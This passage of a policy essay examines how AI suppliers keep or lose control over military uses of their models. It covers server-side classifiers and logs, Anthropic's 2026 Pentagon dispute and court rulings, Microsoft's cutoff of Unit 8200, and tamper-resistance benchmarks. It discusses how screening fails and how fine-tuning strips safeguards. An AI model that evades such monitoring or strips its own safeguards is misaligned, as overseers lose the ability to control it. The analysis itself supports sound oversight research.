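A supplier can keep some control over how a buyer uses its model by running the model on its own servers. The search drone sends its images to those servers and receives detections over the same link. Anyone who captures the drone gets no weights, because none are on board, and the supplier can cut off the buyer's access at any time.

### Screening, logs and the off switch

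A supplier that runs the model can check each request before the model answers it, usually with a classifier, a smaller model trained to recognise forbidden requests. The commercial version of Anthropic's Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in the company's dispute with the Pentagon.

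Logs let the supplier look at many requests together. If a classifier has a chance *s* of recognising any one targeting request, and a customer sends *n* of them, then

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ.

If *s* is only 2%, an invented figure, a single request will almost certainly get through, but a customer who sends 100 has an 87% chance of triggering at least one alarm. The supplier can then read the rest of the log, which may reveal a purpose that no single request does. For example, someone who asks about the vehicles outside the same compound every morning for three weeks is probably not doing search and rescue.

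The formula assumes that each request gives the classifier an independent chance to catch the customer. But a classifier that doesn't recognise one kind of request may miss it every time. Vals AI used almost 200 camera views in its battlefield task, and no company's classifier blocked anything. A classifier with an independent 2% chance of catching each of 200 requests would have had a 98% chance of catching at least one. Current classifiers therefore either recognise far fewer than 2% of such requests or are not designed to detect them.

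The classifier also flags some requests from honest customers. If it wrongly flags one request in 1,000 and a coastguard sends 500 a day, there will be a false alarm every other day on average. That is manageable if a person reviews each one, but dangerous if the service automatically suspends the account during a search.

The supplier can also retrain the model when it finds a weakness, and every customer gets the repaired version. It can cut off a customer's access too. If a coastguard reports a drone lost at sea, the supplier can cancel that drone's login, so a captor gets the aircraft and camera but can't use the model. Keeping the model on the supplier's servers gives a captor less to work with than any other measure a supplier might use, though the captor can still install a free detector on the drone.

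### Where the supplier's control stops

Armed forces do much of their sensitive work on classified networks, which are cut off from the internet. A supplier that delivers a model to such a network may be unable to reach it afterwards. The federal court for the Northern District of California described how this worked for Claude Gov, the version of Claude that the Pentagon has used since March 2025 through other companies' platforms.

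| Control | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov on Pentagon systems |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Shapes what the model refuses | Also present, but tailored to government users |
| Screening | Works in real time and can sometimes intervene | Records risk scores that Anthropic can't see, and can't intervene |
| Usage policy | A longer list of forbidden uses | A shorter list, which Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing |
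| Changing or stopping the model | Anthropic can do both | Anthropic can do neither once the model is deployed |

Anthropic also can't read the department's prompts. It has to train a new model to make any changes, and the department and outside cloud providers test that model before anyone uses it. Most of this evidence came from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing that it had little control, but the government did not rebut it.

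The same problem arises on any server the customer runs, classified or not. A contract may still forbid targeting, but the supplier no longer has logs that would reveal a breach. The supplier could regain some control if its own staff with security clearances worked on the classified network, although they would depend on the customer for access.

A search drone needs its detector on board in case the link fails, but the language model that plans its searches could stay on the supplier's servers. The supplier would then control the planning but not the detector, which is the part that finds people. The supplier would also receive a stream of the customer's pictures, which few armed forces would welcome.

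### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to a military customer. This followed a joint report on 6 August by The Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call that Israel's signals intelligence agency, Unit 8200, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Much of the material was stored in the Netherlands. Sources in the unit told the reporters that the recordings had helped officers prepare air strikes in Gaza.

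Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, and the company opened a review. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the report. Microsoft had therefore disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Its other work for Israel, including cybersecurity, continued.

Microsoft owned the servers but acted only after journalists published the story. Smith said the company had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the customer's content, out of respect for the customer's privacy. In May, after an earlier review, Microsoft had said that it had found no evidence that Israel's military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, and that it could not see what customers did on their own servers. A supplier that promises privacy gives up much of the advantage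 of running the machines, and a military customer will usually insist on that promise.

The Guardian reported that the unit moved the recordings, up to 8,000 terabytes, out of the Netherlands within days of the August article and weeks before Microsoft disabled anything. The newspaper's intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. In October 2025 the same three outlets reported that Project Nimbus, Israel's large cloud contract with Amazon and Google, bars both companies from suspending the government's access even if it breaks their terms of service. If that is right, Amazon could not cut off the unit as Microsoft did without breaching the contract.

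Revocation ended Microsoft's part in the storage, and it may make other customers more careful. It limited the unit's missions only by forcing the unit to move its data. How much money or effort the move took is unknown, but the unit apparently finished the first stage in a few days.

### Two uses that Anthropic wanted excluded

In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic wanted to keep two exclusions, for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These were much narrower than a limit to non-lethal missions, because helping people choose targets remained acceptable. The company had already relaxed its policy for the department to allow foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The Brennan Center's *The Military’s Use of AI, Explained* (2026) reports that the Maven Smart System includes Claude and that the military used it to speed up the analysis of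 targets in Iran.

In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". In January Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered similar wording in all the department's contracts for AI services. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not anticipate when they wrote existing laws. He offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

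Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. Otherwise the department would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or it might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. The Northern District of California later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential. Anthropic refused on the 26th. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and on 3 March Hegseth signed the formal supply-chain risk designation, which rested on two laws.

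Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System*, called the move "a show of force that will not stick". Their prediction has so far held for one of the two designations.

### The California ruling

The first law, section 3252 of the US code on the armed forces, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California held that Anthropic did not fit this definition. She also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for criticising the government, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand.

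Much of Lin's reasoning was technical. The Pentagon's case rested on a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Lin found nothing in the government's record that explained how Anthropic could do so. By the time she ruled, the government had backed away from its claim of a backdoor and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining claim was that it could not trust the company.

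Lin accepted that the department was free to choose another supplier. She objected to the wider penalties, which included telling defence contractors to stop doing any business with Anthropic.

### When influence over a model counts as a risk

The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to "deny" or disrupt its function, among other things. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under this law by two votes to one.

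In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority's argument starts from Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude to prevent tasks the company disapproves of. These restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. A dispute had also arisen over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation abroad, which left the department unsure whether the model would work when needed.

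The majority then read the law's verbs in their plain sense. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), it took "manipulate" to mean control skilfully and "deny" to mean decline to grant, neither of which requires a bad motive. The majority held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," though it assumed that Anthropic's intentions were noble.

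Anthropic replied that it had no remote kill switch. The judges answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). This is the strongest part of the opinion, because a military that depends on a model will want the next one and can't build it itself.

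The other parts have less factual support. One of the refusals involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a health agency using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The operation abroad was reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's role in it, but Amodei told the department before the designation that the company had no objection. The department also tests each new version, so it could reject one that refused too much and keep the old one for a while.

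Every supplier that trains its own model has the influence the majority described. Anthropic differed by refusing a contract term, and the majority gave that refusal as the reason for the exclusion when it rejected the company's free-speech claim. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had meant deceptive and subversive acts and did not mean to punish "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". CCIA, a trade group whose members include technology companies, makes a similar complaint and has an interest in the outcome.

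Both rulings can stand for now because they apply different laws. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower definition, though the two courts disagree about whether the government was punishing speech. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the full court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

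The department has not waited for the outcome. Its technology chief confirmed that 90% of its classified AI work had moved away from Anthropic by September (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). A determined customer therefore took about six months to replace a leading model in most of its classified work.

The appeal ruling is discouraging for a supplier considering a mission limit. The better the supplier can enforce the limit after delivery, the more closely it resembles the risk the majority described, at least if it sells to the US government and they disagree about terms. The ruling matters less for a drone that a coastguard orders specifically for rescue, because the buyer has asked for the restriction.

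### OpenAI's and Google's terms

OpenAI signed an agreement for classified networks on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline ran out. OpenAI's service is cloud-only and involves security-cleared staff, which on paper gives the company more technical control than Anthropic had. If influence over a model were enough to make its supplier a risk, OpenAI would be a greater risk than Anthropic.

But OpenAI's contract leaves more decisions to the customer. Its ban on directing autonomous weapons applies only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The department writes its own policy, so it can narrow the ban unless the contract fixes the policy as it stood at signing. The Intercept concludes that the deal permits any use the government considers legal. Amodei, a competitor who had just lost the business, called the agreed safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to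 his staff.

OpenAI could answer that a safeguard it runs itself is worth more than a promise it can't check, which was all Anthropic had on classified systems. That is a fair point if OpenAI's safeguards block requests that the department considers lawful. No public record shows whether they have done so, and the department's reported wish for "minimal refusal rates" suggests it would object if they did.

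Google's terms are harder to establish. It was one of four companies that signed prototype contracts in July 2025, according to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026). In September 2026 Biddle was still waiting for the government to release the documents on Google's classified work. The Information reported in April that Google had agreed to let its AI be used for any lawful government purpose. Under the reported contract, the AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google has no right to veto lawful operations and must adjust its safety filters at the government's request.

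Google said at the time that it was providing access to its commercial models, including on its own infrastructure. It also sells a version of its Gemini models that runs in the customer's building with no connection to Google.

| | Where the model runs | Who can refuse a use |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, until March 2026 | On department systems, through partners | Anthropic by contract, but it couldn't see or block a breach |
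| OpenAI | In the cloud, with OpenAI's safeguards | OpenAI's safeguards can block requests, but the contract permits all lawful uses |
| Google, as reported | On Google's infrastructure or the customer's | The government, for any lawful use |

None of the three arrangements restricts a model to non-lethal missions. They differ in how much a supplier can do about a few extreme uses.

### Who should be able to say no

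Suppliers have a reasonable case for keeping some control. They know their models' weaknesses better than the customer does, and Amodei presented Anthropic's limits as a judgement about how the models fail, not about how to run a war. A contract that nobody can check is also easy to breach unnoticed, so a supplier that is serious about a limit will want a way to enforce it.

Soldiers have just as good a reason to refuse equipment that someone else can switch off. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the department in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the company's two limits. A commander under attack can't wait for that permission. The Brennan Center, which opposes unlimited military AI, also warns that relying on privately controlled software leaves the Pentagon knowing little about how its most sensitive systems work.

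Smaller states have more to fear, because their suppliers often answer to foreign governments. In March 2025, during a political dispute with Ukraine, the US government temporarily suspended Ukraine's access to an American satellite-image service. Ukraine had broken no rule about how it used the images. A buyer can reasonably worry that an off switch installed to prevent misuse will later be used for other purposes.

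Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that a model with minimal refusals probably has few safeguards or none. She also finds it worrying that private companies make decisions in war that are "ultimately state obligations", whether they are recommending targets or setting limits on a state's military use of AI. A company can change its policy when its management or finances change, and voters cannot remove its executives.

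Her objection is persuasive in principle, but it relies on states to set limits themselves. According to the Brennan Center, Congress has done very little about military AI, and the Pentagon's directive does not ban weapons that find and attack targets without human input. Where the law sets no limits, "all lawful uses" covers nearly everything, so if a company drops its own restriction, no other restriction remains.

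A compromise would let the supplier refuse to provide the next version while leaving the current one running. The customer could then rely on its tools during an operation, and the supplier could end the relationship if it disliked how the customer used them. Anthropic had a similar arrangement on classified systems. The company could not stop a forbidden use of the current version, and the appeals court still considered its influence over the next version too great a risk.

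## Checking that a limit still holds

Before delivery, a supplier can attack its own mission limit in a laboratory and measure how long it lasts. Checking whether the limit is still in place after delivery is a different problem, because whoever has the drone controls it and decides what outsiders see.

### Scoring a safeguard during an attack

Many tests of tamper resistance compare a model only before and after an attack, so a safeguard that fails at step 50 looks the same as one that lasts 400 steps. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, fine-tune a model on harmful material for 500 steps and pause every 100 to test it. Safety is the share of questions about biological hazards that the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. At step *t*,

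score(*t*) = safety(*t*) × capability(*t*).

The final result is in effect the average of these scores over the whole attack. Here are three invented models, each tested at the start, the middle and the end.

| Model | Safety | Capability | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard fails late | 0.7, 0.7, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.42, 0.42, 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Safeguard fails early | 0.7, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.42, 0.24, 0.24 | 0.30 |
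| Model stays safe but stops working | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.54, 0.09, 0.09 | 0.24 |

The first two models would score the same on a test of the end result alone, and the broken model would score highest on a test of safety alone.

One of the 11 real models resembled the broken model. It was a version of Llama 3 8B protected with TAR, the method that simulates attacks during training, and it came last, with an average safety of 0.917 but a capability of only 0.144. A safety of 0.917 means that it answered about 8% of the biology questions correctly. Guessing among four options would get 25%, so the model was probably failing to give usable answers.

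The ranking of the other models is less informative. Dahlgren and Muhamed report that the best of the three defended models outscored an undefended one, but the scores were 0.321 and 0.316, and each test had only 100 questions. A small model that could never answer many biology questions correctly also gets a good safety score without any safeguard.

For a search drone, a tester could replace the biology questions with pictures of military vehicles and the general tests with pictures of swimmers. Multiplying the two scores would then be a problem, because the result falls when an attack ruins the model. A coastguard that retrains its drone for a new camera wants the model to survive, but a supplier would welcome the model failing for a captor. The benchmark by Hossain and colleagues instead doesn't count an attack as successful if it ruins the model. A supplier should therefore publish three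 separate figures for how well the drone finds swimmers as delivered, how well it still finds them after harmless retraining, and how well it recognises tanks after an attack.

### What developers test before release

The November 2026 *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise working on AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese company that develops the GLM models. It calls worst-case tests under harmful fine-tuning "a necessary step for open-weight release". It says testers should have full access to the weights and should also try other kinds of tampering, such as editing the weights directly or merging the model with another. It also says developers should repeat the relevant tests whenever they materially change the training data, the training methods, the tools a model can use or how they release it.

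According to the framework, the test should also assume a skilled attacker even if most users are unskilled, because a professional team can remove the safeguards once and publish the result for ordinary users to download.

These are recommendations, and one of the two organisations behind them releases open-weight models. The framework sets red lines for dangers that include cyberattacks, biological weapons and mass manipulation, but not targeting. A developer could follow it fully without finding out whether a rescue model can learn to recognise tanks.

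Casper and colleagues found no tampering tests in the technical reports for most leading open-weight models. OpenAI's gpt-oss was the only model they knew of whose developer had published fine-tuning attacks run before its release. Developers may have tested more than they published, and later releases may have done better. But a buyer can't rely on a test that nobody outside the company has seen. Casper and colleagues also warn that without common tests, developers have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that do well in evaluations.

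### Checks after delivery

Once the drone has left the factory, a supplier or an exporting government has four main ways to check it.

| Check | What it could reveal | What the owner could withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation, the chip's signed report on its software | A different detector on the drone's own computer | The report, or the existence of a second computer |
| Logs | Software versions, flights, and which terminal received the detections | Some entries, or the whole log on grounds of secrecy |
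| Inspection | Added parts and altered files | The converted drones, or what was on them before the visit |
| End-use monitoring by the exporting state | Drones that are missing or in the wrong hands | What crews do with the drones between visits |

Attestation is the clearest way to tell whether software has been changed, provided that the owner lets the report through. If a drone stops reporting, its owner may be hiding something, or the drone may be behind a mountain. The supplier could treat a month without reports as a breach, but a navy on a long deployment might reasonably object.

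An inspector can compare the software on a drone with the approved version, and can open the case to look for a second computer. Suppose a military has secretly converted 5 of its 50 drones, and inspectors pick 10 at random. The chance that they miss all five is

(40/50) × (39/49) × (38/48) × (37/47) × (36/46) ≈ 31%,

so they have a 69% chance of finding at least one. That is quite good for a day's work. But if the owner chooses which drones to show, or has a week's notice and reloads the approved software, the chance may fall to zero.

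Governments that export arms already do some checking of this kind, called *end-use monitoring*. The US Defense Department's programme, Golden Sentry, covers equipment the government sells or gives to other states, and the State Department's Blue Lantern covers commercial sales. For sensitive items such as portable anti-aircraft missiles, officials visit storage sites and compare serial numbers with a list.

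Even counting equipment is hard in a war. The Pentagon's inspector general found that in June 2023 inventories were overdue for about $1 billion worth of the equipment in Ukraine that needed closer monitoring, or 59% of its total value. The finding didn't show that anyone had diverted the equipment, but the records could not rule it out.

Inspectors also can't tell from a serial number what software a machine runs. In 2022 the US Government Accountability Office reported that Golden Sentry focused on whether recipients kept equipment secure and accounted for, and was not set up to verify how they used it. In one case it examined, Guatemalan forces had used American-supplied Jeeps to intimidate US embassy staff. The Jeeps were not missing or modified. A search drone could likewise pass an inventory every year while its crew used it to find targets for artillery. If the exporter classifies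 the drone as "Non-Arms", as Japan's rules appear to allow, it might not be inventoried at all.

### When the data moves to another system

An officer who receives a position from the drone could send a rescue helicopter or phone an artillery battery. The drone's software, attestation reports and log would look the same either way, because the officer's call happens outside the drone's systems.

A supplier could mark the pictures with a hidden code that identifies the drone they came from. The code might help an investigator who later found one of the pictures in a targeting file, but coordinates read out over the telephone carry no code. Any evidence would then be in the artillery battery's records, which the supplier of a rescue drone has no right to see. Even the owner may lack a usable record, as US Central Command did after the strikes of February 2024.

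Checks after delivery can therefore show that someone has changed a drone. They can't show that nobody has used an unchanged drone for targeting.

### Legal review of weapons

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The military carries out this review itself. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy.

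The treaty doesn't define "means of warfare", so it is not obvious when a surveillance system counts as one. The ICRC's 2006 guide to these reviews covers weapons of all types, including those bought off the shelf, and the ways in which forces intend to use them. It advises officials who are unsure whether something is a weapon to ask the reviewers.

An unarmed drone that a coastguard buys for rescue would normally need no review. If an army fits it with grenades, it clearly needs one. The case for review is also strong if an army connects the drone's detector to a system that aims artillery, because the detector is then part of a weapon system. Lawyers disagree most about a drone or program that only informs people. Klaudia Klonowska, a researcher in international law, has argued for reviewing decision-support systems too, since they affect how commanders apply the law. The objection is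 that a definition this wide could include maps, radios and weather forecasts. A sensible dividing line is whether the military intends to rely on the output to choose or locate targets, though it can change that plan without altering the drone.

The ICRC guide calls for a review when a modification alters an existing weapon's function, and also when someone modifies a weapon that has already passed review. On that reasoning, a software update that stops the screen from freezing needs at most a brief look, but one that enables the detector to tell tanks apart and sends their positions to a battery changes what the system is for. The search drone may never have had a review, so this update would call for its first one. The military would have to start that review, since it may be the only party that knows about the update.

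The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, requires senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. A weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, targets or operating environment change substantially. Testers must also recheck the software after changes. But the directive excludes unarmed platforms, so these rules would not apply to the search drone until someone made it part of a weapon.

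A legal review depends on good test results, and Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that armed forces are adopting AI faster than anyone can test it. It adds that data from one conflict may be unsuitable for testing a system meant for another. Staff are also scarce. According to Opinio Juris, the Pentagon's centre for protecting civilians shrank from about 40 people to nine during 2025. The Pentagon says an AI assistant the centre developed cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97% in an army exercise. No outsider has verified this figure, and it does not measure accuracy.

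Even a thorough legal review would not show a supplier whether its mission limit still holds. States don't have to publish the results, and reviewers ask only whether the use of a system would be lawful. A rescue drone converted to help artillery hit enemy tanks could pass an honest review because that use is usually lawful, even though it breaks the mission limit.

### The UN talks

Diplomats are discussing military AI in two sets of talks, and neither has produced a binding rule. The older talks cover autonomous weapons and take place under a convention on conventional weapons that 128 countries have ratified. Brazil, Austria and five other countries wanted to start negotiating rules this year, but on 21 November 2026 the parties agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 (Associated Press, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Any country can block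 an agreement because the parties decide by consensus, and campaigners blamed Russia and the United States for the weak result. Even if the parties agree on a treaty on autonomous weapons, it would probably not cover an unarmed search drone.

The newer talks, on military AI in general, could cover the search drone because they include decision-support software. The United States supported a General Assembly resolution on military AI in 2024 but opposed the next one in 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The 2025 resolution passed by 167 votes to 5, United Nations records show, and led to a three-day meeting in Geneva in June 2026, which the United States did not attend. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that participants considered options from a binding ban on AI in targeting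 systems to voluntary exchanges of information. They reached no consensus, and Russia opposed any binding measure.

On 30 October a General Assembly committee adopted a third resolution, with 171 states in favour. *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026) says it provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use. The UN's disarmament research institute is also preparing guidelines for companies, which ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) describes as voluntary. The institute's head, Robin Geiss, said that companies' design decisions determine whether military AI is reliable and can operate within the law. The guidelines would be a good place to ask suppliers to test their mission limits and publish the results. For now, a supplier that wants outside inspectors to check its drones has to negotiate that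 with each buyer.

### A test on a system in service

There is no well-known public test of whether a deployed rescue or surveillance system resists being repurposed for lethal missions. A military or supplier may have run one and kept the result secret.

Such a test would start with several drones exactly as a customer receives them. Independent teams would play the people who might turn a drone to targeting: a careless operator, someone with a stolen login, a field unit that has captured one, and a state laboratory. Each team would get a fixed amount of money, time and data, and would try to bring the drone to a stated level of performance at finding and locating military vehicles on a test range. The organisers would record:

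- what each team spent, separately for each route it tried, such as retraining the detector, replacing it or just passing on positions;
- what the same team would have spent on an unrestricted drone that does the job equally well;
- how many people the drone finds in a realistic search, with and without the mission limit;
- whether inspectors who don't know which drones the teams have converted can pick them out using attestation, logs and a physical examination.

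A single overall figure would hide any success the supplier had in blocking the other routes, because passing on positions costs almost nothing. The organisers could publish the costs without the methods.

The test would also need real operators working at a realistic pace. Opinio Juris makes this point about targeting software, and it also applies to a tired rescue crew whose colleagues in another unit keep asking for positions. The test would have to cover more than one range and more than one season, since a detector that struggles over snow may do well over sand.
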